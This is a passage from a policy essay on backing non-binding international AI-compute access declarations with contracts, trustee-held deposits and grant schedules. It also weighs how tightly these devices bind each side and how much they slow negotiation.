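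Finally, enforceable contracts can back the non-binding declaration, as they do in the influenza framework. A cloud company could sign a contract with universities in a low-compute state that requires payment in advance and lists the few reasons for which the company may close the account. A donor could sign a grant agreement that sets the date of each payment. Indonesia and Norway agreed on the tonnes and the price but had not settled the legal arrangements for the transfer. If they had settled those in 2010, Norway could not have given them as a reason for delay.

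A promise of access to a named AI model may be nearly worthless in two years if the company has retired the model by then, so the contract should promise access to whatever the company sells to comparable customers. If export restrictions block delivery, the universities can probably get no more than a refund. On the other side of the exchange, no commercial contract can oblige a parliament to keep a licensing law.

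### Is this still non-binding?

A sceptic might say that if these devices are strong enough to work, they make the exchange binding in practice, and that otherwise they serve no purpose. On this view, it would be more honest to write a treaty.

The sceptic is largely right about the money. Once $4 million sits with a trustee under a signed agreement, the donor can't take it back at will, even if the accompanying declaration is non-binding. But the donor has bound itself only for that sum and can still refuse to provide the next one. A treaty would make it unlawful to leave except on the treaty's terms, whereas a deposit sets a price for leaving that both sides know in advance. Governments that would never accept a treaty may therefore accept a deposit. The recipient's parliament also remains free to repeal the licensing law, though the recipient would then lose the next instalment.

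However, the devices can bind one side far more tightly than the other. A rich donor that withdraws will hardly notice the lost deposit, while a ministry that has moved its tax records onto the donor's cloud may be unable to leave at any price, even if the declaration says it is free to. The arrangement then binds the ministry in practice without giving it the protections of a treaty. The parties could reduce the imbalance by requiring larger deposits from richer participants and guaranteeing the recipient enough time and money to switch suppliers.

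Stronger devices also sacrifice the speed that made the non-binding form attractive. Officials can agree on a reporting page in an afternoon, but a trustee, a panel and a set of contracts could take a year or more to negotiate, and a legislature may reasonably ask to vote on large deposits. For a six-person reporting office, small instalments and a public page are probably enough. The stronger devices are worth the trouble when one side has to do something expensive that it cannot undo.
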